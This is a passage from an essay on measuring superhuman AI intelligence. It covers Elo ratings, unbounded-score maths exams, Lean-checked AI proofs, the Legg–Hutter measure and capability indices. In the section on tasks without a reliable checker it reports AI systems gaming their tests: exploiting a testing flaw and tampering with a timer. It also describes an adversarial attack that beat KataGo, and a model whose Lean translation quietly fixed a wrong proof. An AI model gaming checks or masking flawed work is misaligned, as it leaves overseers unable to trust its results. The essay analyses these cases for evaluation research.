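The main reply, from Yudkowsky, is that the outcome may still be predictable. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. Given the same position, RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. She therefore expects the same from both players in any one position, but very different results from their games. If she gives the strongest move a 50% chance each time, RandomBlue will play it on forty turns in a row only about once in a trillion games.

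If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should also infer that it has probably found something she missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. She is confident that Deep Blue will win because she knows it selects moves for their chance of winning. She could not have reached that confidence by combining her guesses about individual moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* considers an agent that builds a more capable successor and must decide whether to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Deep Blue's programmers similarly could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, which gave them good reason to believe that it would play to win. They still had no guarantee about any particular move.

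Unpredictability alone is not evidence of superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system could surprise people by searching options they find hard to handle, and still be less competent than they are. A judge who went by surprise alone would have no reason to rate Deep Blue above RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random. Hutter suggests that a society of increasing intelligence might come to look like noise. Deep Blue's moves may look like noise to a beginner too, but the beginner can still tell it from a random player because it keeps winning.

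Predicting the outcome normally requires knowing the goal, as the beginner knows the goal of chess, but *Vingean uncertainty* argues that a judge can sometimes manage without knowing it. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that its builders wanted to carry electricity efficiently, whatever they wanted it for, and the quality of the design might show that the builders were far more intelligent than people. This inference depends on what the explorers already know. An engineer in 1850 would not have recognised the cables as superconducting, because physicists discovered superconductivity only in 1911.

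### What the three arguments establish together

None of these arguments shows that people could not recognise a superior mind. If a system keeps winning games, or keeps giving answers that match a record it has not seen, a judge can be confident that it is better at that task, even if he cannot do it himself. But if he finds no difference between a system and himself, he cannot rule out that it is far more capable in ways he cannot perceive.

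These arguments limit measurement more than recognition. Two systems that draw every distinction the judge draws can tie on all his tests, however different they are, and the example of Ben and Dev shows that a test can also rank examinees in the wrong order. Undecidability adds little, since it limits all judges equally and allows evidence about particular machines. A judge who struggles to predict a stronger player's moves cannot reliably mark each one against the move he would have made, because the moves he would mark down may be the best ones. He has to compare results instead, by watching stronger players compete with one another or by having a program check their answers.

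## The view that greater intelligence can be measured by its results

People who want to measure intelligence by its results argue that a judge who cannot follow a stronger mind's reasoning may still be able to check what it produces, because finding a good answer can take much more ability than checking it. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, using mathematical problems where a better answer may require a new idea but a program can measure how good any answer is.

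### Finding an answer and checking it

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn yields a factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication.

As numbers get larger, the difficulty of factoring them grows much faster than the difficulty of checking the answer. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on one processor core. Multiplying the two 125-digit factors by the method taught in schools takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications. At five seconds each, a patient child could do those in about 22 hours, then add up the columns and confirm the answer without knowing how the team found it.

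Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, formalises the distinction between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check that quickly. One example is whether 100 switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition names three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". Finding a setting that works might mean searching through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰, but checking a proposed setting only requires reading down the list.

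Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved this, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the switch puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of switches. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the model's algorithm takes subexponential time, which grows more slowly. If the claim holds, it narrows the gap between finding a solution and checking one, but the gap could still be large. For example, if the time grew as 2 to the power of √n, where n is the number of switches, a puzzle with 10,000 switches could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

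The definition of NP guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". A driver can prove that a delivery round of under 100 km exists by showing one. If no such round exists, there may be no short proof of that. A weaker judge can therefore often confirm that an answer is good without being able to tell whether it is the best.

Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, at least when someone writes out every step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof this way requires no understanding of the subject, and the rules are the same whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it.

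### Contests between stronger players

In a contest, the players test each other, and Elo ratings put the results on a scale. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one.

Suppose a grandmaster has a rating of 2800, engine X has 3200 and engine Y has 3600. The grandmaster's expected score against X is 1/11, or about 9%, and X has the same expected score against Y. The odds multiply, so the grandmaster's expected score against Y is 1/101, or about 1%.

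The grandmaster's games against Y would be a poor way to measure Y. In a match of 100 games, he would score about one point on average. If he scored one, the estimated gap would be 798 rating points, and if he scored two, it would be 676. If he scored none, which would happen in more than a third of such matches if no games were drawn, the estimated gap would be infinite. Testers would get a much more precise estimate from a match between the two engines. If Y scored 91 out of 100 against X, the estimated gap would be 402, and three points more or fewer would change it only to about 480 or 350. Testers need the grandmaster only to place the engines on the same scale as people, and his games against X are enough for that.

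An engine that beat Y as heavily as Y beats X would be rated 4000, and the grandmaster would expect to score about one point in a thousand games against it. Such contests answer part of the subset argument, because they get harder as the players improve, without anyone having to write harder questions. But the game may limit how much intelligence the results can measure. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the results would not change if one became more intelligent.

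In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a famous move, and expert commentators could not tell whether it was brilliant or a mistake. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo was playing the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally play at that stage. AlphaGo's own model of human play gave a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose the move. Some fifty moves later, fighting that had begun in a corner reached the stone, which turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

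Winning a game is weak evidence that any particular move in it was good, since a player can win despite a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model, its own move 37 in the second game was about as unlikely as Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth. Lee won the fourth game, but later analysis suggested that the right reply would have defeated his move. AlphaGo's longer record is stronger evidence of its ability. It won the match 4–1, and an improved version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals the following winter. Someone who knew only the rules of Go could have concluded from those results that AlphaGo was the stronger player.

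### How weak opponents beat strong Go programs

Burden's imagined Deep Blue, which beats the world champion and loses to an amateur, has a real counterpart in Go. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go badly enough for amateurs to beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not respond to until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned this method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

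No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. KataGo beats professionals, so it must have a higher rating than they do. Professionals would beat the attacking program, so they must have a higher rating than it does. But the attacking program beats KataGo, so it must have a higher rating than KataGo, which contradicts the first two rankings. The chain of engines described above works only if the players don't form such a loop.

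KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested the repaired program, and newly trained attackers beat it in 91% of games. The researchers also tried two other defences, repeated rounds of attack and repair and a different type of neural network, but new attackers still won about 80% of games against each.

Burden argues that evaluation is meant to predict how a system will perform in later use. By that standard, KataGo's rating works well for games against ordinary opponents but poorly for games against someone looking for a flaw. The defeats show that a rating depends on which opponents a player has met, not that people were wrong to think KataGo stronger than professionals in normal play. The choice of opponents matters more when evaluating a system that would have real adversaries, such as one guarding a computer network.

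### Scores without a maximum

Many tasks have no opponent, but an examiner can still avoid a test ceiling by asking for the best answer a system can find instead of a correct one. Zhang's exam uses this method. In one task, the system must find a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has at most four connections and can be reached from any other in at most five steps. A program checks both conditions and counts the points. The largest published network has 364 points. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model in the autumn of 2026, produced one with 203 without tools.

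Zhang calls the score for an answer its relative quality, r. If a is the value the answer achieves and h is the value of a reference answer, then

r = a/h when larger values are better,
r = h/a when smaller values are better,
r = 0 when the answer is invalid.

Astra's network therefore scores 203/364, or about 0.56. An answer that matches the reference scores 1, and a better one scores more than 1, with no cap. The overall score is 100 times the average relative quality.

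The exam has 69 problems in 14 families. As far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the best possible answer to any of them. For 30 of the problems, the reference answer is the best published one. For the other 39, it is one that Zhang's own algorithms found, which may be weaker than a published answer.

Nine models took the exam without tools. Their overall scores ranged from 7.55, for a small model called Qwen3.5-4B, to 91.90, for Astra. With tools to run code and search the web, Astra scored 143.16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 180.06. But no model beat any of the 30 published records. Astra with tools matched 29 of them, though it may have looked some of them up online. The only instances with scores above 1 were among the 39 with easier references.

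The overall score is sensitive to a few large wins. In one instance, the task was to find as many strings of 64 symbols as possible such that any three strings have at least one position where all three differ. Astra with tools found 177,147, nine times the reference, which added 13 points to its overall score, whereas matching a published record adds about 1.4. Opus 5.5's lead came mainly from this problem and a family of geometry problems, while Astra did better on the instances with published records.

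The choice of reference can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A finds answers of size 100 and 10 on two problems, and system B finds 50 and 30. With references of 100 and 10, their average relative qualities are 1 and 1.75, so B ranks higher. With references of 10 and 30, the averages are about 5.2 and 3, so A ranks higher. Changing the reference doesn't change the ranking on any single problem, so the individual scores are more trustworthy than the average.

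A ratio is also a poor measure of how much ability an improvement took. One family of problems asks for the longest run of whole numbers, starting at 1, that someone can colour with a given number of colours so that no two numbers and their sum all have the same colour. With eight colours, mathematicians reached 5,286 in 2021, improving on a result of 5,041 from 2000. The newer result would score 1.049 against the older one. That is a gain of less than 0.05 after two decades, whereas a model can gain several points in two hours if the reference result is weak.

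Each problem also has a best possible answer, even if nobody knows it, so no single problem can separate systems indefinitely. Examiners can set larger problems when the existing ones become too easy. For now, there seems to be plenty of room for improvement on the existing ones. For seven colours, the proven upper limit is 8.1 times the best published answer, although that limit may not be achievable. The exam's scale therefore extends past human records, but nobody will have used that part of it to compare AI systems until a model beats a record.

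### Unsolved problems

Some unsolved problems also have answers that a program can check. The research organisation Epoch AI has a collection of them called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which contains 50 problems according to Zhang. The Erdős Problems database, which lists 1,217 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, has no automatic checking. A system that solves an open problem from either collection has done something no person had managed, but how impressive that is depends on how hard people had tried.

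OpenAI published the largest set of such results in 2026, beginning with one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours, and verification in Lean took another 17.

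Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans".

The Lean check also did not cover the paper's exact argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared that argument with the Lean proof and found differences. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different method.

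The same authors give a simpler example of how this can happen. They gave Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to put the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

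Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The machine check is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show that every step in the paper is correct.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error in one also undermined the two others, which depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding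 the faults, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

More claims followed in October and November, some from mathematicians working with Anthropic's Claude. The table shows how far machines and people had checked the main claims by late November 2026. It draws on the reports above and two others, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

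| Claim | Machine checking | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepts a proof | The Clay institute says the problem has "apparently been settled" and is reviewing the proof |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Lean versions exist for about 42% of the main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised; expert review continues |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI, October) | OpenAI has published a Lean version | A group of specialists is to verify and explain it |
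| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | About a million lines of Lean | Five physicists confirmed that the code addresses the right problem; the 1,147-page written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers (Levent Alpöge with Claude, November) | 17 million lines of Lean | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and proof; no person has read all of it |
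| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Full checking must wait for a missing data file | A 79-page paper is available |

The Yang–Mills and Riemann claims come closest to what supporters of judging by results have in mind, because people can be confident of such results without understanding how the system reached them. Lean confirms only the exact statement at the top of a file, so somebody has to check that it states the real problem. That is a much smaller job than following a million lines of proof, and people did it in both cases. The five physicists were satisfied with the Yang–Mills result, although they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, admitted he was not yet expert in the parts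 of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out.

### What a solved problem shows about the solver

A correct proof does not show how much of the work the system did. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, and Claude supplied key steps. For Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year and had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before the pair released it, and that the drafts could not have influenced the system through training. Lean cannot settle where the ideas came from, because it only checks whether a proof is valid. The same problem arose with OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each of the ten results had a Lean certificate, but experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting used existing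 ideas without proper credit.

Judging a model by its results also means counting its failures. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 families represents one solved problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the true rate could be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as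 unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the manuscripts, and suggested that the model had generated them. If so, this weakens the more careful version of the subset argument, which says that people can test a system only with questions they would think to set. A system that generates its own questions and proves its answers in Lean could show abilities that no examiner had thought to look for. People would still have to decide whether the questions were worth answering. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, just one of them verified in Lean, and found only seven relevant.

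### Tasks without a reliable checker

Most of what people value is harder to check than a proof. A government that adopts a 30-year pension plan has to wait decades for the outcome, and it will never see what another plan would have done. Even in mathematics, checking can take a lot of work without a formal version. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Human judges with AI assistance may be able to check more than they could alone, but they would still lack an easy and reliable test.

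Luck is also harder to rule out when results are rare. If 1,024 people guess each year whether the stock market will rise or fall, and both outcomes are equally likely, about one of them should be right ten years in a row by chance. That person's record would look like superior judgement to anyone who didn't know about the other 1,023. A chess player can settle such doubts by playing another hundred games, but a pension planner's results come too rarely for a similar test.

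Automatic checkers have faults, and a system that searches hard for a high score may find them. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote much faster code for graphics chips, then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing program to avoid some of the correctness checks. Later that year METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster.

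A checker's small error rate can matter a great deal when a system makes many attempts. Suppose a checker always accepts correct answers and wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in a million. If only one attempt in 100 million is correct, then over 100 million attempts the checker should accept about 100 wrong answers and one correct one. A system that looked for the checker's mistakes would get even more wrong answers accepted. As problems get harder, correct answers become rarer, so a checker that was reliable enough for weaker systems may not be adequate for stronger ones.

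Lean's core makes this kind of mistake very unlikely, but people can still misuse Lean. Its "sorry" command lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can add assumptions, so a careful reader checks for both. Definitions can mislead too. For example, Lean's standard library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0, so a statement involving division may not mean quite what a mathematician would expect.

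Success in checkable fields may also be weak evidence of other abilities. A superhuman Go program can only play Go. Mathematics is much broader, and solving problems in many of its branches is better evidence of general ability. But developers can use an automatic checker to reward correct mathematical answers during training, as well as to test the finished model, so a system might become much better at proofs than at tasks where nobody can supply such a reward. The October manuscripts are uneven in this way. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, thought some of the papers were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

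## The view that intelligence can be measured without human reference points

A record of solved problems depends on which problems people chose to set and were able to check. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this dependence by scoring agents over all computable tasks, and later researchers have tried to build usable tests on the same principle. Others keep ordinary test questions but use the pattern of results to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is, which gives a scale that can continue past the best human score.

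### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. The agent learns the goal only from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats, so it doesn't need to understand language. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

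The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the agent's intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
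- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

Each additional bit of description halves an environment's weight. The weights have to shrink somehow because E is infinite, so equal weights would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but gives 58 next.

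Suppose that E contained only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.8 in the 3-bit environment and 0.6 in the 5-bit one, while agent B earns 1.0 and 0.2:

A: 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.6 ≈ 0.119
B: 0.125 × 1.0 + 0.03125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.131

B scores higher, although A earns more in total, because B does better in the simpler environment.

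Because of the weights, skill at any one complicated task also hardly affects the score. If the shortest program for chess had 2,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰². Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue would score very low, since it can only play chess. The same arithmetic applies to designing a drug or running a company. Two systems could therefore have almost equal scores and still differ greatly in their skill at tasks people care about.

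The formula does not refer to people, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter's longer paper, calls the measure "in no way anthropocentric". A person would be scored on the same scale as any other agent. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but admit that nobody knows how well people would do in more complex ones.

### AIXI and the top of the scale

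AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score because it is designed to maximise the same weighted average of rewards that the score measures. It starts by giving every computable environment the weight 2^(−K), as the score does. As observations come in, it lowers the weight of environments that fit them poorly. It always chooses the action with the highest average reward across all environments, using the current weights.

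Even AIXI can't score 1, because E includes environments that give no reward whatever the agent does. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can come as close to its score as anyone likes. When distant rewards count for very little, a program could store AIXI's early moves in an enormous table and look them up. The measure therefore has a maximum that is set mathematically, without reference to human performance.

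A top score would not make AIXI the best agent on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of our world would outperform it here, and that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. AIXI would have to learn about roads from experience, so a company's driving software would drive better, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

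### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language might have a single command for sorting a list, while another needs twenty lines. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so their values of K can differ by at most a constant. That constant matters little when descriptions run to millions of bits. But the score weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a difference of only 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

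Two bits are enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose that on another machine, the environment that took 3 bits takes 5, and the one that took 5 takes 3. The agents behave exactly as before, but their scores are now

A: 0.03125 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.100
B: 0.03125 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.056

The ranking of two agents would be the same under every reference machine if one agent did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when E contains all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, someone can write an environment that gives one of them the maximum reward for ever and the other nothing from the point where their actions differ. Whichever agent seems better therefore does worse in some environment, and some reference machine gives that environment nearly all the weight.

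An evaluator can choose a machine on which a version of AIXI built for a different machine scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For any program, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores nearly as high as any agent could. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score, which Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged the problem in 2006. They suggested using only simple reference machines and expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they offered no proof. Another proposal is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but somebody has to choose the standard. Requiring a short translation in only one direction would also allow bad machines. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples,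 a bad machine makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule unless it expects less than some small amount of reward from doing so. If that amount is 0.001, the machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

These results prove that some machines give absurd rankings, but not that rankings of the systems anyone wants to compare would differ among the machines a computer scientist would naturally pick. Evaluators could test this by scoring the same systems on several simple machines and checking whether the order changes, but they would need a version of the measure they could calculate.

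### Versions that a computer can calculate

No program can compute K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, which the halting problem makes impossible in general.

Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. One candidate is Levin's Kt complexity, which adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20, while a 15-bit program that runs for 8 steps has 18 and so counts as simpler. A search for the lowest total always ends, because a program that runs for too long eventually exceeds the best total found so far.

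*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, proposes another way round the problem, an "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient" based on sampling. A computer generates programs by choosing each bit at random with equal odds, tests the agent on each program as an environment, and averages its rewards. A particular 5-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻⁵, so random sampling supplies the weights automatically. If rewards varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 10,000 programs would give the average to within about 0.003.

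The weakness of this kind of test is that complex environments would almost never appear. An environment whose shortest program is 40 bits long would come up roughly once in a trillion draws. The agent would face mostly very simple environments, where two highly capable systems might both score close to the maximum. The test could therefore have a low ceiling, even though the theoretical measure has no human ceiling.

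Examiners can avoid this by choosing questions at each level of complexity instead of drawing them at random. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo helped to develop, grades sequence puzzles by Kt, and researchers have given it to people. In his survey *AI Evaluation* (2016), Hernández-Orallo argues that such tests have an advantage because their difficulty follows from computational principles, so examiners know what they are measuring. Legg and Hutter object that sequence puzzles are too narrow, because the test-taker never has to act and learn from the consequences.

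### SuperARC

The test that Hector Zenil helped to design also grades questions by complexity. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) call it "human-agnostic" and present it as a test for artificial superintelligence. In the version they scored, a model sees a short sequence of 0s and 1s and has to give a formula that reproduces it.

For the sequence 0101010101, a model could write out the ten digits, list the positions of the 1s (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), or give a rule such as "repeat 01 five times". All three are correct, but only the rule captures the pattern. The score is

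φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of the model's answers that are correct rules, correct lists of positions and correct copies. Each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how far those answers compress the sequences.

On 100 such sequences, GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042. It got every sequence right, but only by listing positions. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 both scored 0.033, although 3.7 was right on 81% of the sequences and 3.5 on only 20%. Claude 3.5 matched 3.7's score by finding real rules for 6% of the sequences.

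That tie depends on the factor of 1/10, which the researchers chose in order to reward abstraction. If they had chosen 1/20, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 0.021 and Claude 3.5 about 0.030, putting Claude 3.5 at the top of the table even though it got four out of five answers wrong.

The researchers estimate complexity by running a very large number of small programs and counting how often they produce each short sequence. They have to choose a kind of small program, so the reference-machine objection applies, and it matters most for short sequences. Their own method, which finds rules using the same estimates, gets a perfect score of 1 by design, but a tool that compresses short sequences is not a superintelligence in any ordinary sense. A high score may indicate one ability that a superintelligence would need, and the researchers accept that the test doesn't capture all of human cognition.

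King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading language models are still far from superintelligence. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Why easy questions stop being informative

Item response theory offers a way to estimate ability without deciding in advance how hard each question is. In its common form, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

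p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, e is about 2.718 and a controls how sharply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. With a = 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent, and one unit is worth about 174 Elo points.

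A statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so that the predicted chances match the actual results as closely as possible. The test-takers can all be machines. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every question has a = 1 and the odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A system one unit more able than another therefore has about 2.7 times the odds of answering any question correctly, whatever its difficulty. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford's AIMS Lab, links the model's special status to this "test-free" property. In principle, examiners can use it to compare two superhuman systems on questions that no person could answer, provided somebody can mark the answers.

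The theory also shows how quickly a test becomes less useful. When a = 1, the information one answer gives about ability is p(1 − p).

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed to equal 100 well-matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | about 550 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 10,000 |

A system six units above a 100-question test would make a quarter of a mistake on average, so it would usually get everything right, as would a system ten units above.

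*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in choosing how difficult to make a test's questions. If all the questions in a 1,000-question test have difficulty 0, the typical error in the estimate of ability is 0.06 for a system of ability 0, but 0.64 for one of ability 6. Spreading the difficulties evenly from 0 to 10 gives errors of about 0.14 and 0.10 for the same two systems. This makes the test less precise for the weaker system but keeps it useful as systems improve.

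### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar model to whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

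The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark and model Y only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. X is level with the easy benchmark and Y with the hard one, so Y is three units above X.

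The calculation uses no human scores, and C has no maximum, but its zero and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. That doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year. If they had used e^C as their measure and changed the curve to match, the curve would have fitted the scores equally well and the models would have kept the same order, but the same progress would have been growth of 73% a year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that the index, like IQ, takes its intervals from modelling assumptions.

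Genewein and colleagues regard joining benchmarks in this way as a sound basis for forecasting capabilities by extrapolation. Ho and colleagues are cautious about using it to detect a sudden acceleration. When they simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. One number predicts scores fairly well, and C correlates strongly with time horizons, a measure based on how long tasks take people. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The problem is bigger when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human baselines* adds them to the statistical model and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order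 of difficulty suits both. It therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

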